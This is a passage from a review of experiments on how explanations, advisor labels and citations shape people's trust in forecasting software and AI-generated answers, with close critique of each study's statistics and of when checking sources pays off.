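*The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) describes an earlier experiment by Lawrence and colleagues with forecasting software, a kind of decision support system (DSS). People accepted the software's forecasts more, and became more confident, when the forecasts came with an explanation. Acceptance rose both with technical explanations, about the forecasting method, and with managerial ones, about what the forecast meant for the figures in question. These results fit both the reasons account and the rival view that any explanation makes software look competent.

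Gönül and colleagues then varied the length and confidence of the explanations. They gave 116 business students 30 graphs of what looked like real share prices, each with a forecast for the next week, a range meant to contain the true price 95% of the time, and an explanation of the forecast. The students could change the forecast, the range or both. Each group read explanations that were either short (about a line) or long (four or five lines), and either confident ("definitely", "surely") or tentative ("probably", "possibly").

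The researchers generated the share prices artificially, and the forecasts came from a standard formula that extrapolates the recent level and trend. One explanation attributed a rise in the price to a new government subsidy, which did not exist, and predicted a fall because the rise was excessive. In the terms introduced earlier, the explanations were at best plausible but not faithful.

The explanation's length and confidence made hardly any difference. Students changed between 41% and 45% of the forecasts in every group, and the differences between groups were not significant. They changed the ranges more often. When the explanation was both long and confident, they changed the ranges by an average of 14% of their width, compared with 16% to 17% in the other groups. This small effect is less certain than its reported significance suggests, because the tests treated the 3,480 forecasts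 as independent even though each student made 30 of them.

Acceptance went much more closely with whether students found an explanation helpful. One class of 47 students rated each explanation as they went along:

| Rating of the explanation | Forecasts changed | Average error of the final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 55% | 27% |
| No real value | 41% | 20% |
| Helpful | 27% | 16% |

Students left the forecasts alone in the cases where they ended up more accurate, which could be calibration, but there are other possible reasons. A student who already agreed with a forecast may have rated its explanation more highly. Some of the price series were also three times as variable as others, which made them harder to forecast and may have made the forecasts look less convincing. People who adjust a statistical forecast often make it worse, as Gönül and colleagues note, so students who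 changed less could have done better without being able to pick out the good forecasts. The ratings would be evidence of calibration only if the software's original forecasts had also been more accurate where students rated the explanation helpful.

Reading the wording carefully could not have helped students judge the forecasts. The forecasts varied in accuracy, but each student saw one style of explanation throughout, attached to good and bad forecasts alike, so a word such as "surely" did not indicate whether a particular forecast would turn out well. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it shows only that some kinds of wording were about as persuasive as others.

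Experts can respond to explanations too. *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* (2006) compared how novices and experts used explanations in software that encodes specialist knowledge. The more explanations of the system's recommendations experts consulted, the more closely they followed those recommendations. But people chose which explanations to read, so those already inclined to agree may have read more of them. Following the recommendations more closely is also an improvement only if the recommendations were right.

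The kind of reason an advisor gives also affects how much people weight the advice. *The Effect of Intuitive Advice Justification on Advice Taking* (Tzioti et al., 2013) reports three studies in which advisors justified their advice by intuition or by analysis. People doubted intuitive advice unless something else supported it. They used it more when it came from a senior advisor, and they could give it more weight than analytical advice for products that people buy for the experience.

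Matching the reason to the task in this way seems sensible. Somebody choosing a holiday may learn more from a friend's feeling about a place than from a comparison of hotel prices. But an experimenter can't score that choice as right or wrong, so greater use of the advice shows only that the justification was persuasive. On a task with a correct answer, the experimenter would have to attach both intuitive and analytic justifications to accurate and inaccurate advice, then check whether people gave more weight to accurate advice or to one style of justification. With any kind of reason, if all the advice is equally good, a higher weight shows only that the reasons persuaded people.

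Giving reasons doesn't always persuade people, either. Genetic counsellors explain risks to prospective parents, yet a review that Yaniv cites found that counselling seldom changes people's decisions dramatically. The parents' intentions before counselling were the best predictor of what they did. Yaniv treats this as an example of people discounting advice outside the laboratory. It may be, but decisions about having children depend on values as well as risks, so a couple can believe the counsellor and still keep to their plans.

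### How people judge the quality of advice

People have some ability to tell good advice from bad even when they see only a number. In another of Yaniv's experiments, 76 students estimated dates, and a computer created advice by shifting each student's estimates by 15 to 75 years, half the time towards the true date and half the time away from it. The students saw no reasons and no information about accuracy. Averaged across the groups and distances that Yaniv reports, they gave a weight of about 0.34 to advice shifted towards the true date and about 0.28 to advice shifted away from it. Yaniv's explanation is that the students could recall more from their own knowledge to support the helpful advice.

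People may also judge advice by how far it is from their own answer. In a version of the experiment that used real students' estimates as advice, judges who knew a lot of history gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 in their final answers and distant advice a weight of 0.17. Those who knew less gave distant advice a weight of about 0.5, and they improved more, cutting their errors by 27% compared with 6% for the better informed. This is reasonable, because a date a century from your own estimate is probably wrong if you know roughly when the canal opened, but it may be the best information you have if you don't.

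Hütter and Ache (2016) found a less consistent pattern in *Seeking advice*. They predicted that people would give more weight to advice further from their own estimate, because it is more likely to contain something new, and their main analyses supported this. But in two of their three experiments, the effect reversed when they kept outlying answers in the data, so distance is at best an unreliable guide to how much people will use advice.

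The way an advisor is described affects how much weight people give the advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice. Of the characteristics that Bailey and colleagues examined, including participants' age, gender and culture, only this information about the advisor made an independent difference to the overall weight.

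The gap between poor and neutral advisors is small. Similarly, Yaniv and Kleinberger found that when people learned about advisors from experience, a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain. People generally seem better at identifying excellent advisors than at ignoring bad ones. Judges still move nearly a third of the way toward the advice of someone presented as a novice, which would be too much if the advice were bad.

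Descriptions help only if they are true. Bailey and colleagues warn that people lose the benefit of accurate advice if they think it is poor, and can give too much weight to bad advice that sounds expert. *Trust is a two-way street* proposes that people also rely more on advisors who show trust in them, although this is not usually a sign that the advice is better.

People also give more weight to advice that has more support. Hütter and Ache let people look at as many other estimates of a dish's calories as they wanted before answering. The more estimates people looked at, the more weight they gave to the average. This is sound when the estimates are independent. However, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel report that people trust agreement between sources that are not independent too much, and independent sources that conflict too little. Three reasons drawn from one mistaken textbook might therefore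 persuade someone more than they should.

People can recognise good advice and still fail to use it well. Gönül and colleagues cite research in which people assessed the quality of advice competently but were poor at combining it with their own views. They also describe two experiments in which students with computer training kept ignoring good advice from software, even though this lost them money and they could see that the software was outperforming them.

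People can learn over time from advice given without reasons. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) reports three experiments. In the first, 189 students estimated the distances between European capitals. Some saw an earlier participant's estimate before each final answer, while others saw no advice. The study tested whether advice about one pair of cities would improve a student's unaided first guess about the next pair. Across the experiments, advice did improve these first guesses, particularly when it was good, and the improvement did not depend on telling people how accurate the advisor was. Someone who keeps guessing higher than the advisor can work out that their sense of scale is wrong without hearing an argument.

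Arguments seem to help most when people can exchange them. Mercier points to work by the psychologist Julia Minson in which pairs combined their opinions very well if they could discuss their reasons. Schultze and colleagues cite several experiments in which people made better estimates alone after working through estimates in a group. They suggest that discussion gives people useful reference points. For example, someone who learns that Germany is about 900 kilometres from north to south and 600 from east to west can rule out an estimate of 1,500 kilometres between two German towns.

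A reference point like this could improve calibration because it rules out some answers, and anyone who knows or can look up the size of Germany can check it. In contrast, "We strongly believe that there will be a drop" rules out no answers beyond those the forecast already ruled out.

In a discussion, people can also ask what the other person means, raise an objection and see whether the other person backs down. A nurse who doubts that the kidney result is up to date can ask the ward pharmacist, who may then withdraw the suggestion. A written reason under the software's suggestion stays the same even if the nurse spots a flaw. The success of groups therefore suggests that arguments can help, but it gives only modest reason to expect the same from a display.

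### Labelling advice as coming from an algorithm or a person

The simplest way to show where advice comes from is to label the kind of advisor. Researchers have reported that people use advice from an algorithm less than advice from a person in some cases and more in others. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to use an algorithm's advice less than a person's after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported *algorithm appreciation*, the opposite preference for advice from an algorithm.

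In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), Leffrang, Bösch and Müller review several possible reasons for the disagreement. People object less to algorithms on objective tasks such as forecasting. Experts and people comparing an algorithm's forecast with their own estimate are less inclined than others to favour the algorithm. Patients may fear that medical AI will neglect whatever is unusual about them. This fear is sometimes justified, because a dosing rule that considers only one kidney result ignores everything else about the patient.

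Leffrang and colleagues then ran their own experiment. Participants played the manager of a flood protection organisation who decided how high to stack sandbags beside a river. In each of ten rounds they forecast the water level, saw an advisor's forecast, and gave a final figure. They lost money for every centimetre of error in either direction. Some were told the advice came from "an algorithm" and others that it came from "an expert", but the numbers were the same. The researchers made the first piece of advice badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting funds. The other nine were good.

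Of 100 people recruited, 87 remained after checks on attention and effort. They gave the algorithm's advice a mean weight of 0.40 and the human expert's advice 0.31. The bad first forecast did not turn people against the algorithm more than against the expert. From the second round to the tenth, the weight on advice rose about 0.3 more in the algorithm group than in the expert group.

The evidence for that last difference is thin. It comes from 76 people and was significant at the usual 5% level only after the researchers adjusted for what participants had expected of the advisor. The expert group was nearly seven years older on average, although the analysis accounted for age. The formula for weight also ignored the direction of a change, so a participant who moved away from the advice counted as moving towards it.

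Taken at face value, though, the result shows that the label changed how much people relied on the advice when it could not help them judge it. Both groups received identical forecasts. They also saw the advisor's average past error and, after every round, the true water level, which were much better guides to accuracy than the word "algorithm". Since nine of the ten forecasts were good, giving the advice more weight would usually have made people more accurate, but this was equally true in the expert group.

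A source label may set a general attitude before people consider the specific case, which would fit Himmelstein and Budescu's finding about people's quick initial choices. The label can still be informative when one screen shows advice from several sources that differ in accuracy, or when the reader knows which kinds of case a source gets wrong. For example, a nurse who has learned that a dosing model does badly with very old patients can use the model's name to judge how much to trust its advice for such a patient.

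Leffrang and colleagues warn that people who are reluctant to use an algorithm can come to follow it blindly, and cite an older study in which nearly 80% of participants agreed with a flawed expert system for criminal law. Their experiment could not test that danger because the advisor made its one serious error in the first round, before anyone had a reason to rely on it, rather than in the tenth, when participants were giving the algorithm more weight.

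## Citations as a sign of credibility

The rival explanation is that people take citations as a general sign of competence. If so, a link under the AI's digoxin suggestion could raise a nurse's trust even if the nurse never opens it.

To test whether people treat citations as a sign of credibility, researchers compare sound references with irrelevant, broken or invented ones, and both with no references. If bad references raise trust as much as sound ones do, people are not weighing the evidence in them.

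To test whether references affect trust, a study needs a comparison group that sees none. Readers who don't open the references usually can't tell sound ones from bad ones, so they will trust both equally, whether references raise their trust or have no effect on it.

### Reasons without content

Psychologists used this kind of control long before chatbots existed. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) reported an experiment in which researchers approached 120 adults at a university's copying machines and asked to go first. They gave some people no reason, told others they were in a rush, and said to the rest, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a copier. The favour counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the researcher had more.

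| | Agreed with no reason | Agreed with an empty reason | Agreed with a real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when the favour was big. People may therefore examine a reason more closely when agreeing would inconvenience them. If so, an empty reason on a ward would be most persuasive for the routine proposals that a nurse approves dozens of times a day.

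However, each of these percentages is based on about 20 people. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication, found in the first of its four studies that compliance depended on the kind of reason people heard, which suggests they were listening to it. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a blog post, counts 1,514 citations of the original paper and finds that some authors in several applied fields mention it without scepticism.

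Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in software that recommends food. They divided 30 people into three groups, which saw no explanation, an empty one or a real one. They concluded that empty explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. With only about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

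In a more recent experiment, reported in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), raters classified the size of a prediction model's errors. They always had the same technical information about the prediction, and in some cases they also had an explanation written by a language model, either for that prediction or for a different one. They were right 45% of the time without an explanation, 48% with the matching one and 46% with the mismatched one, but these differences could be due to chance. Both kinds of explanation raised the raters' confidence slightly, although the rise for mismatched ones was only borderline significant (p = 0.051).

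Poor explanations can also make people trust an AI less. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with a bogus explanation, one that sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the AI had reached its answer.

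These participants could see the explanation and object to it. Readers usually have to follow a link to read a cited source, so a bad citation is less likely to put them off.

### Random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, and participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. The citations were numbers after the text, and participants saw a web address only if they moved the mouse over one.

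Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 saw random ones taken from earlier participants' questions. The other 110 saw valid ones, which the researchers found by entering each finished answer into a web search and taking the top results. These were not the chatbot's sources, so in the terms introduced earlier, they were plausible but not faithful.

Mean trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Trust was significantly higher with one or five citations than with none, but the difference between one and five was not significant. If participants had been weighing evidence, five citations should usually have raised trust more than one. A single citation would be enough if participants took it as a sign that the answer had support.

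Ding and colleagues' analysis does not fully support the claim in their abstract that trust increased even when the citations were random. In their regression, adding citations raised trust by 0.394 points, but making them random lowered it by 0.268, so answers with random citations were trusted about 0.13 points more than answers with none. They did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. It easily could be, because the number and spread of the ratings imply a standard error of about 0.11. Their only direct test compared answers without citations, which scored 7.73, with answers whose random citations participants had checked, which scored 7.55. That difference was not significant.

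The lower trust in answers with random citations is also hard to explain. Random citations looked exactly like valid ones until participants moved the mouse over them, and participants checked citations this way in only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). For checking alone to lower average trust by 0.268 points, trust in each checked answer would have had to fall by about 2.7 points. But answers with checked random citations scored only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers, and people who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot significantly less afterwards.

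Much of the gap may therefore be a chance difference between the 87 people who saw random citations and the 110 who saw valid ones. The statistical tests treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, even though each person gave ten of them, so both this gap and the overall effect of citations are less certain than the paper suggests.

The 9.8% figure also overstates how much people checked, because hovering over a number showed only the page's address, not the page itself. Of the people who saw citations, 42% checked at least one. Checking was more common among people with five citations (59 of 101) than among those with one (24 of 96), though five numbers are also easier to hover over by accident.

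People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues relate this to the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, doubt leads people to check. But disappointing sources could also have lowered their trust, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because participants chose what to check.

### Broken and irrelevant links

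In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers that Google's AI had given to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group of 814 people read the text alone, and another of 785 read the same text with clickable references. They rated each answer on five qualities, such as accuracy and bias, using a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

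References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points. These effects are small. The increase in trust is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, about half the effect that Ding and colleagues found. Li and Aral randomly reassigned participants to groups 500 times to see how often chance alone would produce effects this large. The p-values were 0.030 for trust and 0.044 for sharing, so the evidence for an effect is reasonable but not overwhelming.

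The researchers then made a second version of seven of the nine answers, replacing one link in each with a bad one. The bad link was broken in five answers and working but irrelevant in two. Each person in the references group saw the bad version of three answers and the original version of the other four. The bad link changed trust by −0.021 points and willingness to share by −0.008, and neither change was significant. Li and Aral ran the same comparison in three groups whose answers had no second version and found trust differences between −0.012 and −0.028, so the bad link had no more effect on trust than changing nothing.

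Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid or invented. Their comparison supports this for an answer with one bad link, but they showed nobody an answer in which they had replaced every reference. Such an answer might have earned less trust.

A harsher test comes from a query about government policies to fight inflation, which Google itself answered wrongly. Its answer included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral left this query out of the comparison of valid and invalid links because its references had never been valid, but they included it when comparing answers with and without references. It was one of only three queries for which references significantly raised trust. This is one query out of nine, but a reference that should have exposed the error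 made people trust the answer more, as the rival account predicts.

The references attracted some attention. People who had them spent about six seconds longer on each page and made about a third of a click more. If all the extra clicks were on links, people opened roughly one link for every three answers. The extra effort faded after the first few queries. Even on the first page, where people clicked most, those who saw a bad link did not trust the answer significantly less.

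References also raised trust more among people without a college degree and among those who had never worked in technology. These people may be less able to assess a source or have less experience of chatbots citing pages that don't support their answers.

### Why the findings on bad citations differ

The two experiments gave people different chances to notice a bad citation. Ding and colleagues' participants could see an unrelated web address by moving the mouse, whereas Li and Aral's had to click a link to discover it was broken. All of a person's citations were irrelevant in Ding and colleagues' random condition, while Li and Aral broke only one link in a few of the answers. People may also have cared more about questions they had chosen themselves.

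These differences could explain why random citations led to less trust than valid ones in one experiment, while bad links made no difference in the other. But so few people checked the citations that chance is at least as good an explanation. If the results differed by chance, both experiments suggest that people respond to good and bad citations in much the same way.

Neither experiment can show whether citations made people's reliance more accurate. Participants only reported their trust or willingness to share, and the researchers did not compare answers known to be right with answers known to be wrong.

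Sohn, Hong and Park came closer to testing this in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. They showed people quiz answers, half of them wrong, with matching or mismatched citations, and asked them to decide whether to adopt each answer. But they had no group without citations, and their pilot had only six participants.

### Later evidence

Users also seem to reward chatbots for the presence of citations. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's votes on answers from language models that search the web. Votes rose with the number of citations that supported the claims beside them (a coefficient of 0.29), and almost as much with the number of irrelevant ones (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claims had no significant effect. These are correlations, and an answer with many citations may also be longer or more thorough. Still, if users had been reading the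 sources, supporting citations should have raised votes clearly more than irrelevant ones.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *When Should I Trust This?*, but found less of an effect. They showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. In one condition, source icons appeared under the answer. Nobody could open the icons in a screenshot, so the study directly tested the effect of unopened sources. The icons did not significantly raise trust or perceived accuracy compared with no indicator.

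The smallest statistically significant differences between displays in this experiment were about 0.13 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found, but it would probably have detected a large one. Participants also had trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and incorrect ones at 3.63, even though one incorrect answer recommended five times the proper starting dose of the drug. People who can't judge an answer for themselves should be especially open to a sign of credibility, which makes the weak effect of the icons informative. But a row of icons may impress people less than numbered references attached to particular claims.

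The effect of naming sources on trust also depends on the kind of question. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, compared several types of explanation for answers that a language model had based on retrieved documents. Naming the sources raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, people largely ignored the sources. This might partly explain why Li and Aral, who asked mostly about contested policies, found such a small average effect.

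The experiments suggest that citations that readers don't open usually raise trust a little, and on some questions not at all. A small increase can still matter when software answers millions of questions, but it is too small to suggest that people believe any answer that has a citation.

### When it makes sense to trust a cited answer

It can be reasonable to trust a cited answer more, as with a human advisor who gives references. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

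How much a reference should raise someone's trust depends on how often right and wrong answers carry one. Suppose that 70% of answers are right. These invented figures compare a person who gives references mainly when they have looked something up with software that gives them almost every time:

| | Right answers with references | Wrong answers with references | Chance that a cited answer is right | Chance that an uncited answer is right |
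|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60% | 30% | 82% | 57% |
| Software | 94% | 87% | 72% | 52% |

A reference raises the chance that an answer is right from 70% to 82% when it comes from the person, but only to 72% when it comes from the software. A reader who treats the two alike will therefore trust the software's cited answers too much. When the software gives no reference, the chance falls to 52%, so a missing reference is far more informative than a reference. Readers might benefit more from treating missing citations as a warning than from taking citations as reassurance.

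AI search is close to the second row. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran thousands of queries through Google in 2025 and found references on 92% of its AI answers to non-Covid queries, but on only 50% of its AI answers to Covid queries. They attribute the gap to company policy on a sensitive subject. If they are right, a missing reference on a Covid answer reflects the subject more than whether the answer is correct. References could help separate good Covid answers from bad ones if Google's system instead left them out when it had found no support.

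Citations can also help people compare systems. Software that searches the web before answering may well make fewer mistakes than software that relies on its training alone, and references suggest that it searched. References are misleading if the software adds them after writing the answer, as in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. Participants trusted cited answers more, even though the same chatbot had written all the answers without using the cited pages.

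References are an even weaker sign of credibility if they often fail to support the text. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of language models with web access, in which 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for one of the best systems, about 30% of individual claims lacked support. In another 2025 test, AI search engines cited the wrong news source 60% of the time. Those tests used older models, and current ones may do better. An unsupported claim may also be true, since a model can cite the wrong page for a correct fact.

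Readers can learn something from a citation without opening it. A nurse who sees that a link leads to the hospital's own guideline rather than an internet forum has a reason to give it more weight. People seem to use such clues. *Who says that's true?*, Technion's summary of a study of chatbot users, reports that they often settled for a familiar website name instead of asking who was behind the information. But the name is a good clue only if the page supports the answer. If a model cites a respected site for something the site doesn't contain, the answer looks better supported than it is.

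Commercial pressure could make citations an even weaker sign of credibility. If users prefer answers with more citations, including irrelevant ones, developers who tune their models to users' preferences have a reason to add citations even when they don't help. Current products also do little to encourage checking. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine chat systems and concluded that the systems' designs often reduce references to static decoration. Other designs may do better. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations that opened to show the steps of a data analysis tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate.

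## Sources that people can check

A link can raise people's trust slightly even if they don't open it, but it can help them catch a wrong answer only if they read the source. Reading it also has to be easier than working out the answer from scratch. If a nurse needs half an hour with a pharmacology textbook to confirm the software's dose of digoxin, the software has saved no time. The nurse could confirm the dose or spot a mistake in seconds if the relevant row of the hospital's dosing table appeared beside the suggestion.

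### What a source can settle

Fok and Weld think the key question is whether people can verify the answer, and that depends on exactly what the answer claims. In their maze example, a highlighted path can confirm that a route to the exit exists. If the path goes through a wall, that path is wrong, but there may be another route. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit hardly helps, because another exit may be nearer. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

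People can check a suggestion against a cited source only if the source covers what the suggestion claims. If software suggests 125 micrograms of digoxin for a patient whose kidneys work poorly, a guideline that recommends that dose for such patients can confirm the suggestion, but a page that doesn't mention the dose neither confirms nor refutes it. If the software recommends digoxin as the best of three drugs, a page about digoxin alone can't show whether it is better than the other two.

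A quotation can be accurate and still mislead. In Fok and Weld's example, someone asks whether a film review is favourable, and the AI answers yes and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. By contrast, if the AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, a sentence in a trusted biography that gives Ulm as his birthplace is conclusive. A quoted passage confirms an answer only if the reader trusts the document and nothing elsewhere in it could overturn that answer.

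Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in only five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not do better than either alone. In the remaining three it did, but it also did when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as checkable, when the results of the experiments were already public.

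### The cost of checking

Even a source that would settle the question doesn't help people who don't think it's worth reading. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is often a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer, or of doing the task themselves, against the risk of accepting it.

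One simple way to write this is to let *e* be the chance that a suggestion is wrong, *s* the chance that a check would expose the error, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *k* the cost of the check. Checking is then worthwhile only if

*e* × *s* × *L* > *k*

Suppose an analyst is collecting figures for a report, and a wrong figure takes an hour to correct later. If the AI is wrong one time in 20 and a check catches four errors in five, each check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60, or 2.4 minutes. The analyst should therefore read a quoted passage that takes 15 seconds but not spend ten minutes searching a long document. If the AI improves until it is wrong only one time in 200, a check saves about 14 seconds on average, slightly less than the time needed to read the passage. Checking less as software improves may therefore be sensible, although more of the remaining errors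 get through. The calculation changes when someone other than the checker bears the loss, such as a patient who suffers an overdose because a nurse didn't check the dose.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the AI's choice of exit, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

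The highlighted path made no clear difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, or in medium ones. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side. The researchers had expected a reduction in the medium mazes too, and suggested afterwards that these may not have been hard enough. That is possible, but the explanation is difficult to refute if researchers can always adjust what counts as hard.

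Their other results are stronger evidence because the studies directly varied how hard it was to check the AI's answer and the reward for doing so. When people had to trace the AI's path from a list of directions ("left, up, right"), they accepted more wrong answers than when the path was highlighted, and about as many as with no explanation. When the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, making the error obvious, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. Another 114 people were offered a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher.

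These mazes were close to ideal for checking. Everyone knows that a path can't cross a wall, and the display was perfectly diagnostic because every wrong answer had a visible flaw. Errors are rarely so easy to see in sources on real questions, and people may need to know the subject to recognise them.

### Links under an answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how sources affect people's reliance on AI answers to factual questions. They gave 308 US adults eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw an answer to each question from an invented language model called Theta, either alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, or both. Every participant saw one right and one wrong answer in each form, so Theta was right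 half the time, and nobody received feedback.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap (points) | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 | 51.5% |

Sources alone led people to agree with more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as the case for provenance predicts. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers, whereas explanations raised agreement with both.

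By the signal detection formulas given earlier, adding sources to a bare answer mostly improved discrimination, raising *d′* from −0.33 to 0.15 while barely changing the threshold for agreeing (*c* went from −0.61 to −0.55). Adding an explanation mostly made people readier to agree, lowering *c* to −0.86 and raising *d′* only to −0.17.

The improvement started from a very low level. Kim and colleagues wanted questions that people couldn't answer from memory, so they kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. The wrong answer to such questions often sounds more plausible than the right one, which is probably why people shown answers alone agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. Sources may help most when people's intuition misleads them like this, and may help less when people already know the subject.

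The sources were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues took them from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that all were real and relevant and that they tended to be accurate. A reader who opened the links under a wrong answer therefore had a fair chance of finding the right one. In ordinary use, a model may be wrong because it relied on a bad page, and a link to that page would confirm the error. The audits described earlier also found that many real citations don't support the text beside them.

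Even with good sources, people accepted 68% of the wrong answers. They were also more confident than people who saw wrong answers with nothing attached (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92).

Whether sources alone are best depends on how often the AI is right. If people's agreement rates stayed as they are in the table, sources alone would give higher accuracy than sources with an explanation only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people would score about 69% with sources alone, 72% with an explanation alone and 74% with both. They would still catch the most errors with sources alone, 32% compared with 17% for an explanation alone. These figures are extrapolations, and people might agree more often with a more accurate AI.

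#### Who opened the sources

Most of the 308 participants (189) never clicked a source, while 45 clicked at least one every time they had the chance. People opened a source for about 26% of the answers that had sources. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud for a researcher, and they checked sources about 64% of the time. They may have checked more because someone was watching.

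Participants answered correctly 60.1% of the time when they had opened a source and 49.2% when they had not. When the AI's answer was wrong, the figures were 37.0% and 24.2%. But participants chose when to click, and those who clicked may have been more careful or already doubted the answer, so the difference could overstate the benefit of reading the source. More surprisingly, people who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. A relevant page can be long, and a reader may not find the sentence that matters. When participants opened a source, they also spent about a minute longer on the question, for a total of roughly twice the usual time.

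People who didn't open the sources rejected 24.2% of wrong answers, compared with 19.5% when no sources were available. If the links had simply reassured them, they should have rejected fewer. However, the difference could easily be due to chance, and some of these people may have learned something from the web addresses.

#### Contradictions on the page

Readers can sometimes catch an error without opening a source. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half.

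People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. The researchers didn't create the contradictions, and only three questions had them, so something else about those questions might explain part of the difference. Even if the contradictions caused all of it, people still accepted about 70% of the wrong answers that the text in front of them disproved. Checking a contradiction takes little effort, but people have to read closely enough to notice it.

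### Bringing the evidence to the reader

If people skip links because following them takes effort, software can show the evidence directly. Warren, Sun and colleagues did this in a fact-checking task (*Show me the evidence*, 2026). An AI judged eight claims true or false, and 208 people decided whether to use its verdict or ask for more research. They could open each of two evidence documents in the same window with one click. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The evidence included the original quotation, which made this point only about badly placed windmills and added that one on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

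In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong.

This gap is much larger than the one in the experiment with Theta, but the two aren't directly comparable. Warren and colleagues let people ask for more research, so participants who were unsure didn't have to choose an answer. All participants also saw how certain the AI was, and they used its verdict less when its certainty was low. Most importantly, they all had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap the evidence caused. It does show that people will open evidence when it is one click away and their task is to judge the AI.

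Other text on the screen affects whether people open the evidence. Among people who saw no real explanation of the verdict, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw a written explanation. People seem to have used the explanation as a substitute for the evidence. But those who saw explanations did not use significantly more of the wrong verdicts.

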